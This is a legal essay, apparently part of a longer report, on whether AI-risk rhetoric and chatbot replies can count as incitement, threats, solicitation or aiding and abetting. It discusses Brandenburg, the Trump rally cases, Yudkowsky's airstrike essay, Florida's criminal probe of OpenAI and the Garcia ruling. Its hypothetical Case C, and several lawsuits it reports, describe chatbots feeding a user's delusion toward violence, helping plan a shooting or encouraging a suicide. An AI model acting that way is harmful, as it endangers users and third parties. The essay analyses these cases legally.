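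If likelihood were the test's only element, the test would protect popular authors poorly. Suppose a book about AI has a million readers, and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of attacking someone because of it. The chance that at least one of them attacks is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. Any bestseller on an inflammatory subject might therefore count as likely to produce violence.

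*Brandenburg* avoids this result because it requires that *imminent* lawless action be likely. An attack by one reader in a million, at some unknown date, does not count as imminent. The intent requirement also protects the author, because an author who knows about the 63% chance is neither aiming to cause an attack nor practically certain that one will happen.

### Two speeches to a crowd

Two lawsuits against Donald Trump show judges applying the elements to a political speaker with an excitable crowd in front of him.

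At a campaign rally in Louisville in March 2016, Trump interrupted his speech five times to tell the audience to "get 'em out of here", meaning the protesters. Audience members pushed and shoved three protesters and punched one of them in the stomach. The three sued Trump under Kentucky's law against inciting a riot. In *Nwanguma v. Trump* (2018), the Sixth Circuit threw out the claim, largely because Trump had also said "don't hurt 'em". It found that none of his words encouraged violence, even by implication. The trial judge had relied on allegations that Trump intended violence and knew it was likely, but the appeals court, citing *Hess*, held that intent and likelihood are not enough unless the words themselves advocate violence.

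The case also shows that the First Amendment test limits other laws and does not create an offence. Kentucky's statute applies only to someone who urges five or more people to riot, so it could not cover a chatbot's conversation with one user, whatever the chatbot said.

The other lawsuit concerns Trump's speech near the White House on January 6, 2021, shortly before his supporters stormed the Capitol. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2022 that parts of the speech were plausibly incitement, although he accepted that Trump had not explicitly encouraged violence. Trump had told the crowd to "fight like hell" or lose their country, and had then sent thousands of people to march to the Capitol, where he claimed the election was being stolen. The rally's permit did not authorise a march. Mehta concluded that Trump plausibly knew that some of the crowd had come prepared for violence.

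In 2026 Trump asked Judge Mehta of the US District Court for the District of Columbia to reconsider. His lawyers argued that a court must first look at the words alone, and may consider intent and imminence only if the words are unprotected on their face. Mehta refused, because no Supreme Court decision requires judges to read words apart from their context. He pointed to new testimony by the former White House aide Cassidy Hutchinson, who said that Trump knew some supporters had weapons and wanted the metal detectors removed because "they're not here to hurt me". Trump disputes her account.

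Both courts accept that context counts, but they differ in emphasis. The Sixth Circuit looked for encouragement in what Trump said at the rally and gave no weight to what had happened at his other rallies, while Mehta considered weeks of claims about a stolen election. An accuser who wants to find a hidden call for violence in a mild text would much prefer Mehta's approach.

His ruling is also preliminary. He had to read the plaintiffs' allegations in the light most favourable to them, so he found only that incitement was plausible, not that it happened. He also certified the question for immediate appeal, noting substantial ground for disagreement. In June he paused most of the lawsuits during Trump's appeal on a separate claim of presidential immunity, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Wins Delay to Jan. 6 Civil Suits During Bid for Immunity* (2026).

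The most useful passage for judging AI-risk rhetoric is Mehta's answer to a hypothetical. Trump's lawyers asked whether it would also be incitement if a rapper, known for violent lyrics that had already inspired some fans to violence, shouted "Fight the Establishment!" at a concert and the audience then rioted. Mehta replied that the hypothetical was missing several facts. The rapper had not spent weeks telling his fans that the Establishment had robbed them, did not know that they had come ready for violence that day, and did not name the culprits and send the crowd to where they were working.

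A prominent critic of AI companies may match some of those facts, because the critic tells people over a long period that certain companies are endangering their lives, and often names the companies. But the critic normally isn't addressing a crowd, doesn't know that readers are armed and ready that day, and isn't sending them on a march.

### Yudkowsky's essay and Moreno-Gama's document

Critics most often cite a passage in Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 essay in Time, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*. Responding to an open letter that called for a six-month pause, he argued that making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years or more and proposed an international ban on large training runs. If a country that had not joined the ban were building a large cluster of AI chips, he wrote, governments should fear a breach of the ban more than "a shooting conflict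 between nations" and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

This is advocacy of force, and Yudkowsky does not deny it. It does not meet the test for incitement, because he was asking governments to adopt a policy and carry it out with their armed forces. A reader who agreed could act lawfully, for example by voting or writing to a legislator, and could not carry out the airstrike. Similarly, someone who wants the death penalty for a crime is asking the state to kill people, which is different from asking a mob to lynch a suspect.

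A strike on a country that had never signed the treaty might well violate international law. That would be a serious objection to the policy, but it would not make the essay incitement, because governments would still have to negotiate the ban, discover a violation and decide to attack, and none of that was imminent when the essay appeared.

After the attack on Altman's home, Yudkowsky (2026) wrote in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that *Time* had given him one day to write the piece, but that he had thought he was wording that part carefully. He had meant state force to protect an existing ban, and "absolutely not some guy with a truck bomb". He argued that state force can be predictable and avoidable because people can learn the rules and obey them. He added that private attacks would not work, because the other data centres would keep running and other people would replace any executive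 who was killed.

The author wrote this explanation after an attack, when he had an obvious interest in distancing himself from it, so it is weaker evidence of what he meant in 2023 than the original essay is. But the essay's wording supports him, because it refers to an airstrike and a country outside an agreement, and neither would make sense as an instruction to a reader.

Yudkowsky's earlier remarks were less careful. In 2026 he complained that opponents had invented a quotation about "nuking datacenters". A commenter then produced a remark in which he had wondered aloud how to reach a world where the United States and China had signed a treaty that provided for the use of nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky had already withdrawn that phrasing and apologised for it, saying he had not remembered the remark. It is more alarming than the essay, but it too imagined states acting under a treaty.

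The AI engineer John Alioto argues that the airstrike passage is violent rhetoric that helped create the conditions for the attack on Altman's home. Shapira, in *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, disagrees and thinks Yudkowsky was clarifying how any strictly enforced treaty has to work. Alioto's claim is about causes and perhaps about blame, and he could be right about both without Yudkowsky's essay being incitement.

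A different setting could change the legal answer. Suppose a speaker tells an angry crowd outside a data centre that governments should destroy the building, that governments have refused, and that the people inside will finish their work tonight. The speaker has still mentioned only state force, but a judge who reads words in context, as Mehta did, could find an implied call for the crowd to destroy the building.

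Moreno-Gama's own document comes much closer to incitement. In it he allegedly wrote of advocating "for others to kill and commit crimes" and listed possible targets. He apparently emailed a similar version to people at his former college.

If the document is authentic, it encourages crime, and there is strong evidence that he meant it. Imminence would be harder to prove. The FBI agent's affidavit quotes no date or deadline for others to act, and there is no public evidence that anyone who received the email was ready to attack. A prosecutor would therefore have trouble proving incitement even against a man who described himself as advocating murder. Prosecutors charged him over the attack itself.

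### The four cases

| Case | Encourages a crime? | Intends it? | Imminent? | Likely? | Incitement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: writer | No | No sign of it | No | No | No |
| B: forum user | Arguably | Unproven | No | No sign of it | No |
| C: chatbot, "act tonight" | Probably, by implication | Open | Yes | Yes, if the delusion was evident | Open |
| D: chatbot, neutral answers | No | Open | No | No | No |

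The writer's words in Case A meet none of the elements of incitement. Condemning private violence helps the writer's defense but isn't necessary, because asking states to enforce a ban does not encourage a crime.

In Case B, "AI executives deserve to be killed" could be a moral opinion, which the First Amendment protects, or a veiled suggestion that somebody should kill them. An assessor does not have to decide which, because the post names no time and so does not meet the imminence requirement. If the same user had posted it in a group chat whose members were already parked outside an executive's house, the answers on imminence and likelihood could both change.

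The chatbot in Case C comes closest to incitement. "Act" might mean leaving the house or calling the police, so a court that followed the Sixth Circuit closely might find no incitement. But the chatbot has just told the user that a relative is plotting to kill him, which makes violence a natural reading. "Tonight" is about as imminent as written words can be. The likelihood of violence is also easier to assess than it is for a crowd of strangers, because the audience is one person whose earlier messages may show how completely he believes what he reads.

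The question of intent remains open in Case C because the test assumes a speaker with purposes. No one has settled whether a model can intend anything, and the developer's employees may never have seen the reply. A court would have to decide whose state of mind counts.

Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, expects that if the First Amendment protects chatbot output, most injury claims will fail unless the plaintiffs can satisfy the incitement test. Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, points out that output amounting to incitement would not be protected. But incitement requires intent, so this exception would do little to help a victim's family if nobody had that intent.

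Intent is just as uncertain in Case D, but it makes no difference. Neutral factual answers do not encourage anything, so they would not be incitement even if a human had written them.

### The argument over imminence

Critics of the imminence rule say that it suits a street crowd, which usually acts within minutes or goes home, but fits badly with text that someone reads alone, months later. Such a reader may brood over an essay for a long time before buying a weapon, and may never be on the verge of violence while the author is speaking.

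The rule's defenders can reply that judges have always had written and recorded speech in mind. *Schenck* was about pamphlets, and television stations broadcast parts of the Klan film in *Brandenburg* to viewers at home. Case C also shows that someone reading alone can receive a call to imminent violence.

The classic reason for the rule is that delay gives other people time to answer. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1927 that where there is time for discussion, the remedy for harmful speech is more speech. Moreno-Gama's history fits that theory poorly. He had months to hear opposing views, and both PauseAI and Stop AI told him they would ban him for advocating violence. If the allegations are true, those answers did not stop him.

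Bambauer, a professor at the University of Florida, would allow liability in some cases that fall outside *Brandenburg*. She would let a court hold a speaker liable for recklessness, but not negligence, if violence was highly probable beforehand and there is good evidence that the speech caused it. She notes that the law already holds speakers liable for harm that comes through their listeners' reactions. In defamation, for example, the victim loses a job or a reputation because other people believed the lie. Courts can also now obtain far better records of what an attacker read than they could when the Supreme Court decided *Claiborne*.

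Volokh, her co-host, replies that defamation is a poor comparison because false statements of fact have no constitutional value, while harsh criticism of powerful people is essential to democracy. He gives the example of a newspaper that accurately reports police brutality, knowing from experience that some reader may attack the officer. The editors are reckless in the legal sense, but punishing them would deprive the 99% of readers who are peaceful of such reporting in order to restrain the 1% or fewer who are not.

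Bambauer answers that speakers could protect themselves by stating that nobody should resort to violence. She adds that a single newspaper article would not meet her other conditions, partly because people rarely change their minds without hearing a message many times.

Under her proposal, the writer in Case A would still not be liable, having condemned private violence, and Yudkowsky very probably wouldn't be either. The forum user in Case B could not rely on a disclaimer, but a plaintiff would still have to prove that one anonymous post made violence highly probable and caused it. Even this looser test would therefore not reach the AI-risk writers whom critics most want to hold responsible.

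Volokh doubts that the exemption would last. He predicts that once disclaimers became routine, people would call them insincere and demand that legislators close the loophole. The reaction to Yudkowsky supports this prediction, because some critics already treat his airstrike passage as a disguised call for private violence, despite his explanations.

Feldman (2025) also defends the imminence rule in *Blaming Kirk's Killing on Free Speech Is Dangerous*, written after the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, when the Trump administration was blaming political speech for political violence. He traces the American commitment to punishing only the incitement of imminent violence back more than a century. That is too generous to the courts, which upheld the convictions in *Debs* and *Dennis*. Volokh makes the better historical argument, that the Supreme Court tried a looser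 test for decades and found that it suppressed criticism a democracy has to allow.

On the evidence so far, Volokh has the stronger case about general warnings. Critics of the rule have a better argument about a document like Moreno-Gama's, which urges murder and names the targets but sets no date. Volokh himself thinks the law can already punish some speech of that kind as solicitation, because a call to attack particular people can be a crime even if the speaker expects the attack months later.

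## Checking threats, solicitation, and aiding and abetting

Speech that falls short of incitement can still break other criminal laws that do not require imminence. An assessor can check these laws in order of how much has to happen after the speech. Threats and solicitation come first because neither requires anyone to act on what was said. Aiding and abetting comes next because another person must commit the crime, though in some states an attempt is enough. Finally, Massachusetts has convicted a woman whose words overpowered a listener's will, though that listener killed himself rather than someone else.

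### Threats to AI company staff

A true threat is a serious statement that the speaker means to commit unlawful violence. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (reproduced on FindLaw), the Supreme Court decided what mental state prosecutors must prove. Between 2014 and 2016, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, opening new accounts each time she blocked him. Some messages were banal, some suggested that he was watching her, and others were hostile, including "Staying in cyber life is going to kill you." She stopped walking alone and cancelled performances. Colorado convicted him after proving only that a reasonable person would have found the messages threatening.

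The Supreme Court set the judgment aside. It held that the state must also prove that Counterman was reckless about the risk that his messages would come across as threats of violence. That risk concerns how people will understand the messages, not whether violence will follow. A sender can therefore be guilty even if they would never hurt anyone, but not if they are too confused to notice how the messages sound. The Court requires more than recklessness for incitement because incitement is so close to political advocacy.

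Suppose a researcher at an AI company receives the message "What you are building is going to kill you and your children." The wording is close to Counterman's, but it is also the ordinary argument about extinction, addressed to one person. It predicts what AI will do and doesn't suggest that the sender will do anything. The same sentence would read more like a threat if it were a stranger's thirtieth message, sent from a new account with a photograph of the researcher's front door. If the researcher had already told the sender that the messages were frightening and asked them to stop, the sender could hardly claim not to have known how they sounded.

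Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the outcome in *Counterman* but doubted that recklessness should be enough for a single statement. She quoted a lower-court judge's warning that violent rhetoric from people with fringe views is more likely to strike a reasonable person as threatening. Talk of everyone dying can sound threatening to a listener who has never heard the argument that AI could kill everyone. Sotomayor preferred to treat the case as stalking, which raises fewer free-speech problems because the offence lies partly in the repeated, unwanted contact. An assessor looking at a long campaign of messages to staff should also check stalking and harassment laws.

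### Solicitation and the particular crime

The U.S. Supreme Court gave the clearest recent account of solicitation in *United States v. Hansen* (2023). Helaman Hansen had taken nearly $2 million from more than 450 noncitizens by promising them citizenship through "adult adoption", a route that does not exist. He told one man to stay in the country after his visa expired. Prosecutors charged him under a law against encouraging or inducing people to enter or live in the United States illegally. An appeals court struck the law down because, read literally, it covered a lot of ordinary speech.

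The Supreme Court voted seven to two to restore the law, reading it narrowly. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that "encourage" and "induce" have long had a special meaning in criminal law. Solicitation means encouraging an unlawful act with the intent to bring about that particular act. The crime is complete as soon as the encouragement occurs, so it doesn't matter whether or when the listener acts. Hansen's lawyers had argued that the law would criminalize writing an opinion article in support of undocumented immigrants. Barrett answered that the writer of such an article does not intend a specific crime.

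Solicitation does not require imminence because it concerns a particular crime. "Kill this man when he gets home, whenever that is" is a request for one murder, and the delay does not make it a political opinion.

Moreno-Gama's document falls somewhere between general advocacy and a request of that kind. If he sent his list of names and addresses to others and asked them to attack the people on it, that was very close to textbook solicitation. But the passages in the FBI affidavit do not include such a request, and he may have compiled the list for his own use. Neither federal count against him is for solicitation.

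### The publisher of *Hit Man*

Speech can also help someone who has already decided to commit a crime. In January 1992 James Perry ordered the book *Hit Man: A Technical Manual for Independent Contractors* from its publisher, Paladin Enterprises. The following year he killed three people for money: a woman, her eight-year-old son and the boy's nurse. He followed at least 20 of the book's instructions, according to McHugh. The victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders. A trial judge ruled for Paladin on First Amendment grounds, but the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that ruling in 1997.

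Gillman, Graber and Whittington (2013) reprint the main passages of the opinion in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*. Judge Michael Luttig held that the First Amendment did not bar the claim. He wrote that the book's instructions were so detailed that it was "as if the instructor were literally present" with the murderer. Because the book taught methods of killing rather than advocating violence in the abstract, he saw no need to apply *Brandenburg*'s imminence requirement.

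The Paladin case did not remove protection from all dangerous instructions, though people sometimes cite it as if it had. Its reach was narrower because Paladin had conceded the most difficult point, its intent. Hauprich's *A Triple Homicide, a Book Publisher, and the First Amendment* quotes Paladin's concessions that it had marketed its books to attract and assist criminals, and that it "intended and had knowledge" that they would use the books to plan and carry out murder for hire. Paladin made these concessions only for that stage of the case, apparently confident that the First Amendment would protect it anyway, and kept the right to dispute them later. At a trial it could have argued that most of the roughly 13,000 buyers were merely curious. The parties settled instead, so no jury decided what Paladin had actually intended.

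Luttig's reasoning depended on the publisher's purpose. He allowed that the First Amendment may sometimes prevent liability where a publisher merely foresaw or knew that someone could misuse the information. He also rejected the media companies' fear of lawsuits over copycat crimes, because a filmmaker whose work inspires a murder did not make the film to help a murderer.

A chatbot resembles Luttig's instructor more than the book did, because it can answer follow-up questions and adapt to the user's plans. But a developer's purpose is usually much harder to prove than Paladin's. A company that built a chatbot for contract killers and advertised it to them would be in Paladin's position, unlike a company selling a general assistant used mostly for homework and computer code.

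### Services open to everyone

Two later Supreme Court decisions protect such companies further. Both came in civil suits, but the Court relied heavily on the criminal law of aiding and abetting.

In 2017, a gunman acting for the Islamic State killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. One victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google, alleging that they had knowingly let the group recruit and raise funds on their platforms for years. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). According to the official summary on Justia, aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in another person's wrong. The companies had given the Islamic State the same service as everyone else, and the family did not allege that anyone had used the platforms to plan the attack.

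Courts consider the defendant's help and state of mind together, so weaker evidence of one requires stronger evidence of the other. The family's case rested mainly on what the companies had failed to do, and the family could not identify any duty to cut off customers who used the service for crime. By the same reasoning, it would be hard to treat OpenAI's failure to call the police before Tumbler Ridge as aiding and abetting, although a civil court might ask whether the company had a duty to warn.

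In 2025, the Supreme Court used similar reasoning to reject Mexico's suit against seven American gun manufacturers over weapons that reached criminals in Mexico. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for a unanimous Court that a manufacturer is not an accomplice of every independent retailer it fails to control (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson*, 2025). Howe (2025), in *Justices reject Mexico's suit against gun manufacturers*, adds that Mexico had not identified the dealers who supposedly broke the law, and that the industry-wide practices it complained about were lawful in themselves.

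These decisions help an AI developer against the charge that it knew some users, somewhere, would plan violence. With hundreds of millions of users, a developer can be close to certain that some will, but that is not knowledge of any particular attack. *Taamneh* is a weaker defence for a chatbot than for a social network, because the platforms carried and recommended other people's posts, while a chatbot writes the answer itself. If the log shows a user planning a shooting with the chatbot's help, the connection to the crime is also far closer than any the nightclub victim's family alleged. The developer's best remaining argument is that nobody at the company knew about the plan.

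That argument would fail if the company had made sure not to find out. Courts can treat someone as knowing a fact if they believed it was very probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. Reading few private conversations is not enough to show deliberate avoidance, since privacy and cost are good reasons not to read them.

### Words that overpower the listener

In *Commonwealth v. Carter*, a Massachusetts judge convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter in 2017 over her boyfriend's suicide. For some time she had urged him to kill himself, in messages such as "You just need to do it." As his truck filled with carbon monoxide, he had second thoughts and phoned her, and she told him to get back in. Her sentence required her to serve 15 months, and the state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2019.

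The trial judge convicted her for ordering her boyfriend back into the truck and then doing nothing to save him. He did not convict her for the earlier messages, because he found that her boyfriend had broken the chain of events by getting out. The higher court accepted that her pressure on a vulnerable young man had overcome his will to live. Involuntary manslaughter in Massachusetts requires wanton or reckless conduct, so the prosecution did not have to prove that she wanted him dead.

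Jay Edelson, a lawyer suing OpenAI over a teenager's suicide, draws on *Carter* in his interview with McHugh and compares the chatbot's conduct to coercion. Adam Kunz, who studies cults, told McHugh that coercion in law requires intent, which AI cannot currently have. That objection is too strong for *Carter*, where recklessness was enough. But Carter knew the man, knew he was in danger and told him what to do when he hesitated. An executive who knows that some unidentified users are fragile is in a very different position.

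The reasoning in suicide cases is harder to extend to an attack on someone else. After a suicide, only the speaker is left to prosecute, so the court has to decide whether the dead person's choice was really his own. The law normally holds a murderer responsible for the killing, and rarely excuses him even if someone threatened his life to make him do it. A court is therefore unlikely to find that mere persuasion made the killing the speaker's act instead. It could still convict them both, but would usually require proof that the speaker had the intent needed for solicitation or aiding and abetting.

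The argument works better if the killer was insane. Criminal law has long held that someone who uses a person who is not legally responsible to commit a crime is guilty as if he had committed it himself, and the Model Penal Code has a version of this rule. Suppose a man knows that his neighbour is delusional and tells the neighbour that the neighbour's mother is about to poison him, hoping he will kill her. The man could be guilty of murder even if a court acquits the neighbour. If the man only wanted to frighten the neighbour but ignored an obvious danger, a manslaughter charge would be arguable, and *Carter* would support it.

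### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

Florida is trying to apply these ideas to a company. On April 21, 2026, its attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation into whether OpenAI is responsible for ChatGPT's part in the Florida State University shooting. His office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) explains the legal theory, which is that under Florida law anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime that someone then commits or attempts may be a principal, as guilty as the person who carried it out.

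Uthmeier told reporters that "if that bot were a person", it would face a charge as a principal in first-degree murder, according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026). OpenAI denied responsibility. *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible* (Schneider, 2026) notes that Uthmeier was running for election that November, which is a reason to treat his press conference as one side's argument.

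Comparing ChatGPT to a person takes for granted the intent that a prosecutor would have to prove. Florida's standard jury instruction on principals requires a conscious intent that the criminal act be done, a condition the press release omits. A helpdesk worker who answered the gunman's questions because he took them for idle curiosity would be guilty of nothing. He would be a principal if he realised what the man was planning and kept answering because he wanted it to succeed. Calling ChatGPT a person does not settle which case applies. Even if the full logs show that the questions gave the plan away, a prosecutor would still need to find somebody who understood them and intended to help.

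Corporations can commit crimes, as Uthmeier said, but they normally do so through people. Under federal law, a company can be guilty if an employee committed an offence on the job, at least partly for the company's benefit. The Model Penal Code generally holds a company guilty of most serious crimes only if the board or a senior manager authorised or recklessly tolerated the offence. Because ChatGPT is neither an employee nor a manager, a prosecutor who wants to use its answers against OpenAI has to connect them to the mental state of someone who is. No public evidence shows that any employee read the gunman's conversations before the shooting.

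Florida seems to be looking for that connection in the company's internal documents. Its subpoenas request policies and training materials on users' threats and on reporting crimes to the police, organisation charts, and lists of the employees who work on ChatGPT. Uthmeier said his decision about charging the company would depend on what such documents contain. They could show that executives knew users might plan attacks and chose weak safeguards. That would be evidence of negligence, or perhaps recklessness, and might support a lesser charge, but it would be far from proof that they intended to help one student kill people. The request for policies also covers documents up to April 17, 2026, a year after the shooting, and anything written in that year is poor evidence of what people at the company were thinking beforehand.

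Uthmeier has a better argument for changing the law. If a company replaces a worker with a model, and the model does something that would have been a crime if the worker had done it, it seems odd that automating the job should mean that no crime occurred. In September 2026 he proposed criminal penalties for corporations whose chatbots "engage in crimes" (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). The proposal suggests that existing law may not cover the company, though prosecutors also ask for clearer statutes when they think they could win without them. Legislators would have to decide whether a company can be guilty when nobody in it was at fault, which criminal law seldom allows for crimes as serious as murder.

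*Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida* (Rohrer, 2026) reports that the investigation was still open on September 8. Later that month, Uthmeier made a new filing in a separate suit that he had brought against OpenAI on June 1. *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) reports that the filing seeks to prevent development by the company. The September coverage describes a criminal investigation but no prosecution.

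### Verdicts on Cases A to D

Case C needs two rows because the answer depends so much on who wrote the words.

| Case | Threat | Solicitation | Aiding and abetting | Overpowering the will |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: writer | No | No | No | No |
| B: forum user | Not as posted | Probably not | Probably not | No |
| C: if a human had written it | No | Yes, if the human meant violence | Yes, if the human meant violence and it followed | Arguable |
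| C: developer | No | No, without a culpable employee | No, without a culpable employee | Unlikely |
| D: developer | No | No | No | No |

The writer in Case A threatens nobody and asks only states to act. An attacker may have found the essay persuasive, but the writer did not intend to help with a crime.

The user in Case B says what executives deserve but doesn't say who will do it or ask any particular person to. Sending the same sentence to an executive's private address, after several hostile messages, could make it a threat. Adding a name and "someone on this forum should do it" would bring it much closer to solicitation, even without a date. Aiding and abetting would require proof that the user meant to encourage the attack that happened.

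A human who wrote the messages in Case C would be in serious legal trouble. The messages single out one victim, press one listener to act, and exploit a delusion the writer could see. They are not a threat, because they predict that the relative, not the writer, will be violent. Because "act" is ambiguous, a prosecutor would need the rest of the conversation to prove that the writer wanted violence.

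If one of the developer's employees in Case C had read the conversation, understood the danger and let the chatbot continue, that could be evidence of recklessness and might support a manslaughter charge against the developer. Solicitation and aiding and abetting would still require intent.

The developer in Case D gave neutral answers and had no purpose like the one Paladin conceded. If the user had announced a plan to kill, a human who kept answering could have become an accomplice. The developer's guilt would still have depended on what the people running it knew and intended.

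## Deciding whether a chatbot's output is speech and whose intent counts

A chatbot has no constitutional rights, and it may be unable to intend anything in the sense criminal law requires. If the First Amendment still protects its output, a victim's family in Case C may have to prove incitement, which requires an intent that perhaps nobody had. If it does not, the family can rely on ordinary negligence and product law, but a legislature could also dictate what chatbots tell people about politics.

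The dilemma is not quite so stark, because incitement is only one kind of unprotected speech. Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, points out that criminal solicitation, extortion and libel are no more protected when they come from AI than when they come from a person. Some lawsuits also target something other than the chatbot's words. A widow suing over the Florida State University shooting says OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to alert someone when police might need to investigate, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. OpenAI could add such an alert without changing ChatGPT's answers.

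If a court ruled that a chatbot's output is not speech, the family would still have to prove fault and causation, and a prosecutor would still have to prove a guilty mind.

### The case for protecting the output

Hardly anyone claims that today's chatbots have rights of their own. Supporters of protecting chatbot output as speech rely on the rights of the developer and the user. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson made both arguments in a 2023 article, *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*. They suggest that in many common cases the output is the speech of the chatbot's creators, a view Salib reports and disagrees with in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*. They put even more weight on the rights of users, who listen to a chatbot and also use it to speak.

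The argument based on developers' free-speech rights starts with how companies make a model. The free-speech group FIRE, in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), describes training and fine-tuning as expressive decisions that lead to the output the developer wants. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026), a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, compares those decisions to a newspaper editor's. Barthold relies on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court treated a social network's choices about ranking, labelling and removing posts as protected editing. Barthold adds that when Google's image generator kept producing pictures of Asian Vikings and Black Nazis in 2024, people blamed Google for the opinions they saw in the pictures, and Google changed the system.

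The Google episode shows that a company can express a view through a general trait of its model, but not that every sentence the model produces is the company's expression. In Case C, the developer would readily deny that it had meant to tell a man his relative was plotting to kill him. A company can argue that it could not have known what a user planned, as OpenAI has over the Florida State University shooting, and still claim its chatbot's answers as its own expression, but each argument makes the other less convincing.

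Barthold replies that the First Amendment has never required a human to choose every detail. The organisers of a Boston parade had a right to put it on even though they did not edit the marchers' messages, and Jackson Pollock did not know exactly where his paint would land. Neither comparison quite fits. The marchers were people with messages of their own, and Pollock could look at the canvas before showing it to anyone, whereas a developer normally doesn't see a chatbot's reply before the user does.

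The argument from listeners' rights is stronger because it does not depend on finding a speaker. A federal law let the post office hold back a Chinese magazine until the addressee returned a card asking for it. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down this requirement because it limited the addressee's rights. Barthold reasons that if Americans may read foreign propaganda, they may read the output of a machine. Without some protection of this kind, Florida could forbid ChatGPT to criticise its governor, to use an example from Libertarian Guide's *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*.

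*Lamont* fits a reader who wants information that the government is keeping from him. It fits Case C less well, because the relative is the one in danger and never saw the messages or had a chance to answer them. Some supporters of protection also have reservations. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, thinks a chatbot's words are obviously speech, but is uncomfortable celebrating a right to receive them when the listener was allegedly addicted and used them to harm himself. Barthold concedes that plaintiffs might get around the First Amendment if a chatbot actively facilitated a suicide, but thinks the standard of proof should be high.

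### The argument that nobody is speaking

Salib, a law professor who also advises the Center for AI Safety, argues that no one with First Amendment rights communicates anything when ChatGPT answers a question. In his view, a model learns its own internal rules in training, and these are too complex for anyone to interpret, so the developer cannot specify or predict the answers in any detail. The developer also isn't trying to say anything in particular, because a general chatbot is meant to be able to express almost any idea, including ones its makers would reject. Salib compares developers to parents, whose children's words are not the parents' expression.

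Salib argues that the user is not speaking through the chatbot either, because people ask it questions to get something other than their own thoughts. Salib also denies that the output is the company's speech, because a corporation's speech rights come from those of the people in it, and none of those people is speaking.

The comparison with parents understates how much control developers have. Developers can run thousands of test conversations with a model and retrain it before release, which parents cannot do with a child. Companies train chatbots to refuse certain requests and to avoid taking sides on certain subjects. When a chatbot gives a refusal that its developer deliberately trained it to give, the developer does seem to be communicating something. Salib allows for narrow exceptions, but they widen as developers get better at shaping their models' output.

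Salib's title is also stronger than the paper's conclusion. Salib accepts that, even if output is not protected speech, people have a protected interest in listening to it and in using it as a tool for their own speech. Restrictions on listening and on tools face easier constitutional tests than direct restrictions on speech. So Salib and Barthold agree that users have rights at stake, but disagree about how strong a reason the government needs to override them. Salib was writing about laws to prevent AI-assisted cyberattacks and pandemics, but the easier tests would also help a family suing for damages, because an award of damages counts as a restriction on speech.

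### Sunstein on the humans involved

For Sunstein, the important question is which human speakers and listeners a restriction affects. He does not try to settle whether AI has rights. A law that bans a viewpoint is generally unconstitutional even if it applies only to chatbots, because people want to hear that viewpoint. The Florida law protecting the state's governor from criticism would therefore fail.

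Sunstein treats the mental state similarly. Suppose Jones asks ChatGPT for a libellous statement about a neighbour and posts the result online. Sunstein would treat Jones like a journalist who repeats another journalist's story, and ask whether Jones knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. By the same reasoning, the forum user in Case B would be responsible for his post even if a chatbot had drafted it, and the writer in Case A would keep full protection.

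But Case C has no equivalent of Jones, because the chatbot's words went straight to the delusional user without a human first reading them and deciding to pass them on. Sunstein raises the possibility of AI producing unprotected speech "on its own", but says it is not yet clear what that would mean. His rule that unprotected speech stays unprotected when it comes from AI cannot settle the case either, because whether the reply is incitement depends partly on intent, and someone first has to decide whose intent counts.

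Still, Sunstein's approach is the best place to start, because it separates two disputes that the other writers tend to treat as one. Unlike a family suing over one message to one delusional man, a state that bans criticism of its governor is trying to control what everyone can read. A court could therefore strike down the ban and allow the lawsuit without contradicting itself.

### What the judge decided in *Garcia*

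The best-known ruling so far came in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot app Character.AI, after the death of her son, who had become attached to a chatbot playing a queen from *Game of Thrones*. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal district court in Orlando allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed.

The company had argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbots' speech. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, as the Supreme Court once allowed a beer seller to assert the rights of young male customers. The company also had to show that the output was speech. It had compared its chatbots to video game characters and to people on social media, but Conway found that it had not explained how they were alike.

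Conway turned for guidance to Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*. Barrett had imagined a platform that tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and lets the tool decide which posts those are. She asked whether a human being has then made an expressive choice, but did not answer. Conway thought Character.AI's output was more like that situation than like ordinary editing, and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that it was speech "at this stage".

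Conway was deciding only whether the lawsuit could continue, and she left open whether chatbot output is speech. Her order is easy to misreport as a ruling that it is not. FIRE urged her to let an appeals court take up the question at once. The parties settled in January 2026, so the order sets no binding rule, and a district judge's order would not have bound other judges anyway.

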